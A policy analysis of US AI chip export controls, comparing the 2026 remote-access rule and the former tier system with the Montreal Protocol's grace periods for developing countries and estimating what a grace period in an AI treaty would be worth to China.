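Before this rule, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS had advised in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, because nothing crossed the border. As Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains, US export controls therefore did not stop a foreign data center from serving customers in countries where it could not have sent the chips.

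The new rule does not redefine renting as an export. It regulates the supply of chips to the data center. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or to their subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. Measured in H100s, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

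That is about 760 H100s, or fewer of a more powerful chip. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to do a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. A run one-tenth as large would take about a year. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to develop smaller models and run finished ones, but not enough at one site to compete in training the largest.

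BIS adds up the capacity of data centers that share resources over a network and work as one, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among connected buildings. It does not add up unconnected sites, so a Chinese company could rent just under 760 H100s from each of several unrelated operators. These chips would be useful for answering users' questions or running many small experiments, but much less useful for a single large training run, in which the chips must exchange data constantly.

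The control also applies when a data center changes customers. If an operator in Thailand bought chips to serve Thai banks and later rented 1,000 of them to a company from Beijing, it would need a license for the change, even though the original sale was lawful. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they could be refused chips in the future.

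Two features make the control less severe than a ban. BIS will review applications case by case and has not set a presumption of denial. It also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that selects products in an online shop or posts on a social network, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. ByteDance, for example, could apparently keep renting large numbers of chips to recommend videos, but its supplier would need a license if ByteDance used them to train a large language model. An operator may find it hard to tell these uses apart, since the same chips can do both.

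The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the control "a logical extension of existing controls", because Chinese companies already needed a license to receive the chips. Elsewhere in the text, BIS made claims about the legal status of earlier data-center projects that had given Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster objected to these claims as contestable. The legal status of these projects matters to operators because many of them had relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

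### Chips that Chinese companies design themselves

The last part of the rule affects Chinese companies that design their own AI chips and want a foreign factory to make them. Under an earlier BIS rule, manufacturers such as TSMC must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-center chips unless the designer is approved or other evidence shows otherwise. The November rule lets manufacturers use fewer kinds of evidence when the designer is in a country that needs a license for AI chips.

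The rule is meant to give the US government oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. A Chinese designer will find it harder to present an AI chip as an ordinary processor and have it made in Taiwan. The rule does not directly stop SMIC from making the same chip in China, although older controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips SMIC can produce.

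### China's response

Both ministries responded on November 17, before the rule took effect. The commerce ministry said that the United States had stretched the concept of national security and interfered in normal business between Chinese and foreign companies. It also argued that the measures went against the consensus between the two countries' leaders. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the ministry called for consultation but threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted.

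Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, meaning a country's attempts to apply its laws beyond its borders. Guo also promised "necessary measures" to protect China's interests, according to Xinhua's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026).

The charge of long-arm jurisdiction has some basis, because the rule can require a Thai company to get permission from Washington before renting a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese customer. The United States justifies this by pointing to the American technology in the chip. China's conduct is less consistent than its statements. It protested against losing remote access to American chips while blocking large imports of H200s that Washington had approved. The two positions are still compatible, since a government can want its companies to depend less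 on foreign chips over time and also object when another country tries to cut them off.

### Does a tier system still exist?

The table compares how the two rules treat a buyer from each place that is not a subsidiary of a Chinese company.

| Destination | Under the 2025 rule | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Japan | No license for qualifying buyers | No license |
| Poland, India | License and quota for large orders | No license |
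| Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | License and quota for large orders | License, no quota |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil | License and quota for large orders | License, unless the buyer is a US company; no quota |
| China | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for H200-class chips sent from the United States |
| Russia, Iran | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

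The tiers arguably still exist in substance. Some countries can buy advanced chips freely, others need permission, and the D:5 countries and Macau should generally expect a refusal. Companies from the most restricted group face its restrictions even when they operate elsewhere. BIS can move more countries into the middle group, and its warning about downgrading a country's status implies a ranking.

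But most of the 2025 system's distinctive features are gone. There are no national quotas and no list of 19 trusted destinations. Poland and India, which had the strongest reason to complain about second-tier status, now face no license requirement based on their location. The middle group is smaller and has a different purpose. The Diffusion Rule limited how much compute Tier 2 countries could build up for themselves, whereas BIS chose the five new countries because it feared that chips sent there would end up in China. The 2023 controls had already divided countries into those that needed no license, those that needed one and those that would probably be refused one.

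The second view is more convincing. The United States still ranks countries, but it has dropped the plan to ration AI chips worldwide and returned to a system aimed mainly at China. China's rank has not changed. It is still in Country Group D:5, and its one clear gain since May 2025, case-by-case review for H200-class chips, came from a change in licensing policy.

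## How ozone and climate treaties treat developing countries, and how the tiers compare

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, puts China among the developing countries that get extra time and outside money to meet their obligations, while US chip rules keep it in the most restricted group.

Scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, and halons, used to put out fires, threatened the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits these chemicals, took effect in January 1989 and now has 198 parties. It limited developed countries first and let developing countries increase their use before their own limits began, according to *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), an Earth Negotiations Bulletin report on UN ozone talks.

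### Who qualifies for extra time

Diplomats call the favored countries Article 5 parties, after the article that defines them. The current text appears in *Article 5*, from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. It covers developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the original CFCs and halons per person per year, either when the treaty took effect for them or at some time before 1999. These countries may delay the limits by ten years "in order to meet [their] basic domestic needs".

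Consumption here means production plus imports minus exports, so chemicals a country makes and exports do not count. The treaty also weights each chemical by how much ozone it can destroy. A country of 10 million people could consume just under 3,000 weighted tonnes a year and still qualify.

Article 5 does not define "developing country" or mention income. Whether a country qualified depended mostly on the kilogram test, and it could not get the delay until it had submitted complete data showing that it was below the limit, according to an Ozone Secretariat meeting document. In 1993 the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/4* recorded that Cyprus, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates did not qualify, because each consumed more than 0.3 kilograms per person. The parties agreed to reconsider if they received new data. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and the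 United Arab Emirates now have Article 5 status. A wealthy country could therefore get the grace period if it used little enough of the chemicals.

An Article 5 party could not increase its use without limit during the delay. It had to stay at or below 0.3 kilograms per person. China had about 1.15 billion people in 1991, so its ceiling was:

0.3 kg × 1,150,000,000 = 345,000 tonnes a year

China's consumption stayed well below the ceiling, so the ceiling hardly restrained it. The baseline mattered more. Once the limits began, each Article 5 party measured its cuts from its average consumption in 1995–1997, or from 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower. A country whose consumption grew quickly before 1997 therefore started from a higher level.

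The treaty also let an Article 5 party notify the secretariat if it could not buy enough of the chemicals before its own limits began, and the other parties then had to decide how to respond. Other articles let developed countries exceed their own production limits somewhat to supply Article 5 parties.

### Money and technology

The 1987 Montreal Protocol offered developing countries little help. In the first version of *Article 5*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the parties agreed to "facilitate" access to safer substitutes and the provision of aid, but they did not create a fund or name an amount. They replaced this with firmer commitments in London in 1990.

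The main one was the Multilateral Fund. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* requires the treaty's financial mechanism, which includes the fund, to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 parties, meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty. Suppose a refrigerator maker needs a new production line that would cost $1 million with CFCs and $1.4 million without them. The fund covers the incremental cost of $400,000, and the company pays the $1 million it would have spent anyway. Developed countries finance the fund in proportion to their UN dues.

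Donors and recipients share control. The parties try to decide by consensus. If they fail, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the Article 5 (developing-country) parties voting and a majority of the others. This rule stops developing countries, which have the numbers to win most votes at the UN, from setting the donors' bill alone, and it stops donors from imposing terms alone.

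The London meeting also added a duty to transfer technology. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10A*, each party must take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best available safe substitutes reach Article 5 parties quickly and "under fair and most favourable conditions". The duty is loosely worded. It binds governments, although companies own most of the patents, and it does not set a price. It covers only related technologies and substitutes for the harmful chemicals, so it gives no one a right to better methods of making CFCs.

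Paragraph 5 of Article 5 links these promises to the duties of developing countries. These countries' capacity to comply, and their actual compliance, "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the financial help and the technology transfer. A country that has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply, because the help was inadequate, can notify the secretariat. The parties must consider the case at their next meeting, and they cannot start the treaty's non-compliance procedure against that country until they have decided on a response. The clause makes broken promises by donors a recognized defense, but it doesn't cancel the country's duty, since the parties still decide what happens next.

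Countries still disagree about the size of the fund. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.230–1.692 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the talks. In July, China and several other developing countries had asked for funding that matched the panel's estimates. The United States and Australia replied that the previous round had far exceeded what developing countries needed. The unspent $335 million supports their claim, at least for the past three years.

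### The ban on trade with outsiders

The treaty also penalizes countries that stay out. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, parties had to ban imports of the original CFCs and halons from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. Later paragraphs extend the bans to other chemicals and to products that contain them, such as refrigerators. Parties must also discourage the export to non-parties of technology for making these chemicals, and they may not give new subsidies for such exports.

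The explicit export ban in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* bound only Article 5 parties in the 1987 version, but it binds every party in the current version.

The ban was meant to give countries a reason to join the treaty and to discourage CFC producers from moving to places outside it. Negotiators later disagreed about which purpose had mattered more, according to Brack, who studied the treaty's trade rules. A country outside the treaty could escape the ban by joining, or by satisfying the parties that it was already keeping to the treaty's limits and submitting data to prove it.

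Members can lose trading rights too. In November 2025 the parties suspended North Korea's trade in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an early replacement for CFCs that does less damage to ozone. They had never done this to a party before.

### China as an Article 5 party

*The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, by Zhao and Ortolano, draws on interviews with officials to explain why China stayed out of the treaty at first. The State Planning Commission feared that joining would slow economic growth. The chemical ministry worried about plants that had just opened. The ministry in charge of refrigerator makers wanted to join, because the trade ban would shut Chinese refrigerators containing CFCs out of member countries. The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help.

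At a meeting in Helsinki in 1989, China proposed an international fund and lobbied for one with India. They argued that developed countries had done most of the damage and should bear most of the cost. Both could also have increased their CFC use very quickly, which gave them bargaining power. The parties created the fund in 1990, and China joined the treaty on June 14, 1991.

China's use then grew fast. By 1996 it was the world's largest producer and consumer of ozone-depleting chemicals, and in 1997 it accounted for 34% of production and 30% of consumption. Its share rose partly because developed countries had stopped using halons in 1994 and CFCs in 1996, but its refrigerator, foam and fire-protection industries were also growing rapidly. China built up its own industry during the grace period. In 1991 it imported 40% of the CFCs it consumed. By 1997 imports had fallen to 5%, and it was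 exporting halons.

The Chinese government had set voluntary targets for 1996, but production was 94% above target and consumption 65% above. Zhao and Ortolano blame an inexperienced national office, vague rules and the exclusion of the local environmental bureaus that normally enforced such rules. More than 1,000 small foam makers received no money from the fund, and many had never heard of it or of the requirement to cut CFCs. Some industrial ministries had a reason to overstate their sectors' use, since a higher figure could bring in more aid.

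China faced no penalty under the treaty for missing these targets, because they were voluntary. High consumption in 1996 also raised the level at which China later had to freeze its consumption, because 1996 was one of the three baseline years.

Results improved after the government brought in the local bureaus in 1997. By the end of 1999 China had frozen its use of the main CFCs and halons, ahead of the 2002 deadline for halons. The fund had also begun to pay for whole sectors at a time, in yearly installments that China received only if it met that year's target. Global Policy Forum reported that by 2007 the authorities had closed 31 factories that made CFCs or halons, with money from the fund and support from the World Bank.

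The table compares the deadlines for developed countries with those for China.

| Chemicals | Developed countries | China |
|---|---|---|
| Halons | End of use by 1994 | Freeze in 2002, end by 2010 |
| CFCs | End of use by 1996 | Freeze in 1999, end by 2010 |
| HCFCs | End of use by 2020, apart from servicing | Freeze in 2013, end by 2030, apart from servicing |
| Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) | First limit in 2019, 85% cut by 2036 | Freeze in 2024, 80% cut by 2045 |

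The ten-year delay grew to 14 years for CFCs and 16 for halons. The 1990 schedule required developed countries to phase out both by 2000, and developing countries by 2010. Developed countries then moved their deadlines earlier, while the 2010 deadline for developing countries stayed the same.

China had to cut its HCFC use to 90% of its baseline (the 2009–2010 average) in 2015, 65% in 2020 and 32.5% in 2025. From 2030 to 2040 it may still use an average of 2.5% of the baseline a year, mainly to service old equipment. In 2013 the fund agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end HCFC production, including idle factory capacity, according to ACHR News' *April 25, 2013* (2013).

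The Ozone Secretariat reports that the fund had approved $1.576 billion for China by the end of 2025. That is about $46 million a year since 1991, a modest sum for ending the largest remaining source of these chemicals. But the treaty had advantages that other agreements may lack. Substitutes existed for most uses, and Zhao and Ortolano note that compliance cost China far less than action on climate change would have. The money also gave Beijing a reason to move early, because officials feared that donors would lose interest.

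China was slower where it lacked good substitutes. Its farmers relied on the pesticide methyl bromide, and the agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly opposed the 1992 amendment that added it to the treaty. China needed aid to test alternatives but could not get more without accepting the amendment, which it did in 2003.

### China's place in the Kigali Amendment

HFCs, which replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many products, do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce them, this time dividing developing countries into two groups. Group 2, which has the later schedule, consists of India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states, including Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025*. China is in Group 1 with most other developing countries.

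China accepted the amendment in June 2021. Its HFC use has been frozen at the baseline since 2024 and must fall to 90% of the baseline in 2029, 70% in 2035, 50% in 2040 and 20% in 2045. Group 2 freezes in 2028 and reaches its final level, 15%, in 2047. Compared with developed countries, China starts five years later, finishes nine years later and may keep using a slightly larger share of its baseline.

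The US Senate has objected to China's status as a developing country, and so has the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that opposes the treaty. The institute describes the schedule for developing countries as a full decade slower, which somewhat overstates the gap. Its objection to the classification is stronger, because China's status has not changed since it joined, although it now has the world's second-largest economy. Even with the extra time, HFC production and consumption in Article 5 parties as a whole began to fall in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

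### The climate treaties

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), agreed in 1992, sorts countries by name rather than by a numerical test like the 0.3-kilogram limit. Annex I lists the developed countries and the former communist states of Europe. Annex II lists the richer members of that group, which must also help pay for action in developing countries. Every other party, including China, counts as a developing country.

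The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for Annex I countries only. China had no target, and the treaty set no date for one to begin, so China received an exemption rather than a grace period. The United States demanded commitments from China and other developing countries, and never ratified the protocol. China's carbon dioxide emissions have roughly quadrupled since 1992, and it is now the world's largest emitter.

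The Paris Agreement of 2015 moved away from fixed lists. Every party submits a plan and chooses its own targets and dates. China has pledged to reach net-zero emissions by 2060, ten years after the Biden administration's target date for the United States. The principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" remains. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the November 2026 climate conference, restates it and counts 167 parties with new plans.

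The ozone treaty is a better comparison with the tiers than either climate treaty, because it is the only one of the three with a grace period in which a country accepts a duty and a date for meeting it at the same time.

### The tiers and the ozone scheme, point by point

| | Montreal Protocol, Article 5 | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Developing country with consumption below 0.3 kg per person | Trust for Tier 1, US arms embargo for Tier 3, all others in Tier 2 |
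| Who decides | The parties to the treaty | The US government |
| What differs | Timing of duties, and aid | Access to chips and model weights |
| Duration | Fixed dates for each chemical | Quotas for 2025–2027, no end date for Tier 3 |
| Way out | The delay expires, and a country can ask to give up its status | No procedure from Tier 2 to Tier 1; an end to the embargo for Tier 3 |

A government could work out whether it met the ozone test and could challenge the result with better data, but Poland had no similar way to check why it had missed Tier 1. The ozone ceiling was also a limit per person, so a more populous country could use more ozone-depleting chemicals in total, while every Tier 2 country had the same quota of chips.

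The parties to the ozone treaty decide together who counts as a developing country, and this can become political. The State of Palestine has asked for Article 5 status, and the United States and Israel stated reservations, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). Applicants can still argue their case at the meetings, whereas under the Diffusion Rule countries could only send comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

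The largest difference is that the Diffusion Rule gave foreign governments no duties. An Article 5 party has the same kind of duty as a developed country but performs it later, whereas China had no duty under the rule that a grace period could postpone.

Article 4 is the part of the ozone treaty most like an export control, because it cuts countries off from goods and technology. But it applies only to countries that have not accepted the treaty's limits. China ended its cut-off by joining the treaty in 1991, whereas it could not have left Tier 3 of the US export controls by signing an agreement.

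The delays in the ozone treaty also have set dates. Companies in China have known since 2016 that HFC limits would tighten in 2029. The D:5 controls have no schedule, so Chinese companies cannot plan for when they might end.

The ozone treaty and the US export-control tiers are somewhat alike in how countries leave a group. Under the treaty, a developing country can ask to give up its status, as Slovenia did, according to the Ozone Secretariat's index of decisions. But Article 5 has no step that removes a country because it has become rich. China has stayed in the treaty's favorable group and in the unfavorable group under US rules, even though its economy has changed enormously.

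### Did the tiers reverse the treaties' logic?

The treaties favor developing countries, while the tiers favored rich ones. The tiers' membership gives some support to the view that they reverse the treaties' approach. All 18 foreign destinations in Tier 1 are wealthy, and all but South Korea and Taiwan are on the climate convention's Annex I list. At the other end, D:5 includes Haiti, Somalia and Sudan, which UNFCCC (2025) lists as least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states. A US environmental regulation reproduced by FindLaw (2025) names Afghanistan, China and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as Article 5 parties, and the US government also places all three in D:5.

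But the tiers often separated countries of similar wealth. Haiti and Timor-Leste are both among the least developed countries, yet Haiti was in Tier 3 because of an arms embargo, and Timor-Leste was in Tier 2 with Switzerland. The Emirates were also in Tier 2, although they are richer per person than several Tier 1 countries. Russia is an Annex I country and has never had a grace period under the ozone treaty, but it was in Tier 3. Arms embargoes explain these placements much better than income does.

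The goods are also different. Article 10A promises developing countries substitutes that make a harmful chemical unnecessary. Its closest equivalent in AI would be a promise to share safety methods, which the Diffusion Rule did not restrict. Countries need advanced chips to build the powerful systems that an AI treaty would presumably limit, so in that respect a chip is more like a CFC plant than a CFC substitute. The comparison is imperfect because chips also run harmless and useful software, and because the ozone treaty did help developing countries obtain the controlled chemicals themselves during their grace period.

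The argument for a reversal is stronger for administrative capacity than for wealth. Under the ozone treaty, a weak administration is a reason for help. The fund paid to train Chinese managers and technicians, and to set up an information office for a government that could not yet collect reliable data. BIS reserved Tier 1 for governments that could already prevent diversion, and a Tier 2 company that wanted large numbers of chips had to pay for its own guards, audits and secure buildings. A poor country with few customs inspectors would have received more time and money under the ozone treaty, but fewer chips under the tiers.

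This applies to countries such as Timor-Leste, but much less to China. China has a capable administration and could have met many of the technical conditions, but the rule excluded it anyway. Its companies had less access because the US government sees China as a military rival, a category that the ozone treaty does not have.

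## What a grace period would be worth to China under chip controls

No government appears to have offered China a grace period in an AI agreement, and the main published proposals do not include one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four would ban training a model with more than a set number of operations. The limit ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ across these proposals, and each applies the same limit to all countries. The other four focus on verification and do not specify a limit.

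Proposals that discuss China at length also give it the same duties as the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement led by the two countries, with the same training limits for both. Finke (2026) assumes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that China and the NATO members sign up to one limit, which rises in steps for everyone. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) describes a scenario, Plan A, in which the United States and China pause development of the most advanced AI together in 2035 and restart in 2040.

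A grace period for China is hypothetical, and its value would depend on terms that nobody has written. The closest official statement came in July 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "locked-in access" to AI for developing countries, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. He was asking for technology and did not mention extra time.

A grace period could give China a later or higher cap on compute, a later start for testing and reporting duties, or money and technology of the kind the ozone treaty provides.

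### A later or higher cap on compute

Suppose a treaty caps the compute each country may use for advanced AI. Let S be the compute China can obtain from all sources, including its own chips, licensed imports and remote access. Let C be the standard cap and G the higher cap China gets during the grace period.

Under the standard cap, China can use S or C, whichever is smaller, because it can't use chips it does not have and may not use more than the treaty allows. During the grace period, it can use the smaller of S and G. The concession is worth the difference:

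Value = min(S, G) − min(S, C)

With a standard cap of 100 units and a temporary one of 300, the results are:

| Compute China can obtain (S) | Usable under the cap of 100 | Usable under the cap of 300 | Value of the grace period |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 180 | 100 | 180 | 80 |
| 400 | 100 | 300 | 200 |

In the first row, chip controls keep China below the standard cap, so permission to exceed the cap is worth nothing. China would gain more from 20 extra units of chips, which it could use without any exemption. In the last row, China has enough chips that only the treaty limits it. If the grace period suspended the cap entirely, the value in that row would rise to 300, while the value in the first row would stay at zero.

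China's supply would probably grow over the years of a grace period. Suppose S starts at 60 and rises by half each year. Over five years it would be 60, 90, 135, 203 and 304, and the grace period would be worth 0, 0, 35, 103 and 200. About 90% of the total falls in the last two years, so China would gain little from a short grace period and would have a strong reason to ask for a long one to be extended. The last years would be worth less if the standard cap also rose, as in Finke's design. If it reached 300 for everyone in the fourth year, only the 35 units from the third year would remain.

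A concession that has no effect today still has some value as insurance. If Chinese officials thought S was equally likely to be 80 or 180, the grace period's expected value to them would be 40. The formula leaves out any value they might see in it as a sign of status or as a precedent.

### How much compute China can obtain

Analysts usually measure a country's compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total processing speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up every source:

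| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the world's AI compute. The next day ChinaTalk published another writer's independent estimate, based on how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. It also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the second writer warned that both estimates could be wrong by offsetting amounts.

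An older count points to a similar share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that China had 15% of the computing performance in its dataset in March 2025, against about 75% for the United States. But the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and it counts machines by where they are located, regardless of who uses them.

Smuggling and remote access are the hardest parts to estimate. ChinaTalk's estimate of the chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of a single plot to sell Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a research collection from an institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that a total of 660,000 had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It also reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in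 2024–2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggled chips could account for much of the difference.

China's own production is easier to follow because it depends mostly on one company. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of the compute Nvidia will ship, or at most 6% at the top of the uncertainty range. The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Half of the 2026 chips use a slower type of memory.

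If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make around one million H100-equivalents in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, it could make 12–18 million in 2030. SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of processors a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to Huawei. This is compatible with the lower estimates because processors need fast memory to perform well as AI chips.

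If the standard cap were two million H100-equivalents for a whole country and the temporary cap were six million, the formula would put the grace period's value at 0.8 million, using ChinaTalk's median of 2.8 million. At the low end of the range the grace period would be worth nothing, and at the high end it would be worth 2.8 million, as much compute as China is now thought to have. The negotiators would not know how much compute they were trading.

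US policy could also change the grace period's value after the treaty was signed. The remote-access rule of November 2026 covers more than a third of ChinaTalk's total. If China lost all of that share, S would fall to about 1.8 million and the grace period would be worth nothing. The loss will probably be smaller, because the rule is not an outright ban.

Licensed imports could make up for part of the loss. According to a Fudan University summary of a Reuters report, about 10 approved Chinese companies could each buy up to 75,000 H200s. Buying the full amount would add about 750,000 H100-equivalents and bring S back to almost 2.6 million, but only if Beijing allowed the imports.

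### Limits on a single training run

The proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* mostly limit individual training runs rather than a country's total compute. For such a limit, S is the most compute one Chinese developer could gather for one model, and C may be low enough for Chinese developers to exceed easily.

An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed completes about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. At that rate, a 100-day run at the lowest proposed limit, 10²⁴ operations, would need about 290 H100s. A run at 10²⁵ would need about 2,900, and one at 10²⁷, the limit in two of the proposals, would need about 292,000.

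Even under chip controls, a grace period would be worth something to China if the treaty set the lowest limit on training, the 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose. They estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that many to train its R1 model. If China had a temporary limit of 10²⁵, DeepSeek could train another model with as much computation as R1, while American companies could not.

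At 10²⁷, the controls would matter a great deal. China has several times the 292,000 H100s needed, but they are spread across different sites and companies. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use their rented chips for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays, although this would be less of a problem for a run within one foreign data center. Smuggled chips are also hard to use in a large cluster, since Nvidia would not service it. A Chinese developer might not reach the standard limit during the grace period, let alone a higher one.

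### A later start for testing and reporting

An AI treaty would probably include duties that depend little on how many chips a country has, such as outside testing before a model's release or reports on large training runs. If the treaty required three months of testing and China's duty started five years late, a Chinese company could spend those years releasing each model three months sooner than an American competitor with otherwise the same schedule. It would also save the cost of the tests and avoid disclosing its methods. More chips would let it serve more customers, but it would gain the three months whether China had 80 units of compute or 400.

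This delay has value only if the duty covers models that Chinese companies can train. *How to Catch a GPU* lists some proposals that would begin licensing or monitoring at 10²² operations and others at 10²⁵. DeepSeek-R1 is far above 10²² but below 10²⁵, so a delay would have helped DeepSeek only under the lower threshold.

The chip supply matters even less to limits on research. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods as well as the size of training runs, because better methods have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If China could continue this research at that pace while everyone else stopped, its 80 units of compute would be equivalent to 240 after one year. It is doubtful that Chinese researchers could keep up the pace alone, since the historical rate reflects work in many countries. But even at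 half that rate, they would soon make up for the missing 20 units.

If China reported late, the other parties could not tell whether it was staying under the temporary cap. Without Chinese reports and inspections, they would have to estimate the country's compute from outside, as ChinaTalk did, and ChinaTalk's highest estimate is more than twice its lowest. The ozone treaty avoided this problem by making developing countries submit their data before they could use the delay. An AI treaty could do the same and postpone only the testing.

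### Money and technology

Technology help is the form that conflicts most directly with US policy. A promise to supply China with advanced chips, or the machines to make them, would commit the US to delivering goods for which BIS now generally refuses licenses. In the formula, such help raises S and does not change the caps.

Chips and a grace period are worth more together than separately. Suppose China has 80 units of compute and the standard cap is 100. Raising the cap to 300 during a grace period would add no usable compute by itself, and supplying another 100 units of chips under the standard cap would add only 20. Doing both would add 100. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to ask for chips along with a higher cap, and American officials who wanted to keep the controls would have equally good reason to offer only the higher cap.

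Money would conflict less clearly with the chip controls, because a treaty fund could pay for many things. Brookings reports that Chinese AI companies, especially startups, lack capital as well as chips. A fund could help them rent compute or buy the weaker chips they are already allowed to have. It could also pay for Chinese chip factories, but that would undermine the controls. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's slow progress partly to restrictions on the machines that print the finest circuits, and does not expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. Money alone would not buy those machines, but it might speed up China's work on replacements.

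Western governments could share testing methods or train inspectors without sending China any restricted chips. But China needs this kind of help much less than most developing countries do.

### A freeze at current holdings

A treaty could also freeze each country's AI compute at its current level instead of setting a common cap. This would favor the country that is ahead by preserving its lead for as long as the freeze lasted. By ChinaTalk's figures, the rest of the world has about six times as much AI compute as China, and the United States has access to much of it. If the treaty counted only chips inside China's borders, the ratio would be about ten to one.

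The United States also leads in models, by about seven months according to Finke and by "several months or more" according to Brookings. In an open race, China can hope to close that gap. If both sides stop, as in Plan A, Gan shows that the gap stays fixed, so China would come out of a five-year pause still about seven months of progress behind.

Even with the chip controls in full force, a grace period would be worth much more to China under a freeze than under a common cap. A freeze sets the cap at what China already has, so every chip added during the grace period is a gain. Huawei's 2026 output alone would add 880,000 H100-equivalents to the roughly 1.8 million already in the country, an increase of almost half. The controls can make a grace period worthless only when the standard cap is above China's supply.

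A low common limit has the opposite effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead, because new models in both countries would have to stay under the same low limit. American companies, however, would still have the larger models they had already trained.

### Could China overtake during the delay?

The ozone treaty could let China increase its use of harmful chemicals because no other country saw Chinese refrigerators as a threat. The security objection to a grace period in AI is that China is close behind the United States in a technology with military uses, and could take the lead while American companies were held back. NIPP (2026), an American think tank on defense policy, argued that China would gain by slowing other countries' AI development while trying to speed up its own. Anthropic makes a related case for keeping the chip controls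 tight, arguing that they have kept China behind and that the next few years will settle the balance of power. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in the controls.

Gan's model gives an idea of how quickly this could happen. The country that is behind, the follower, advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, for example from published methods. If the leader stops, there is less and less to learn as the gap closes, so the follower slows down. Catching up therefore takes longer than the original lead:

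Catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

In this formula, ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. When u is 3.9, the ratio is about 2, so a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up. If a treaty stopped American development immediately and gave China five more years, China would catch up after one year and could use the other four to move ahead.

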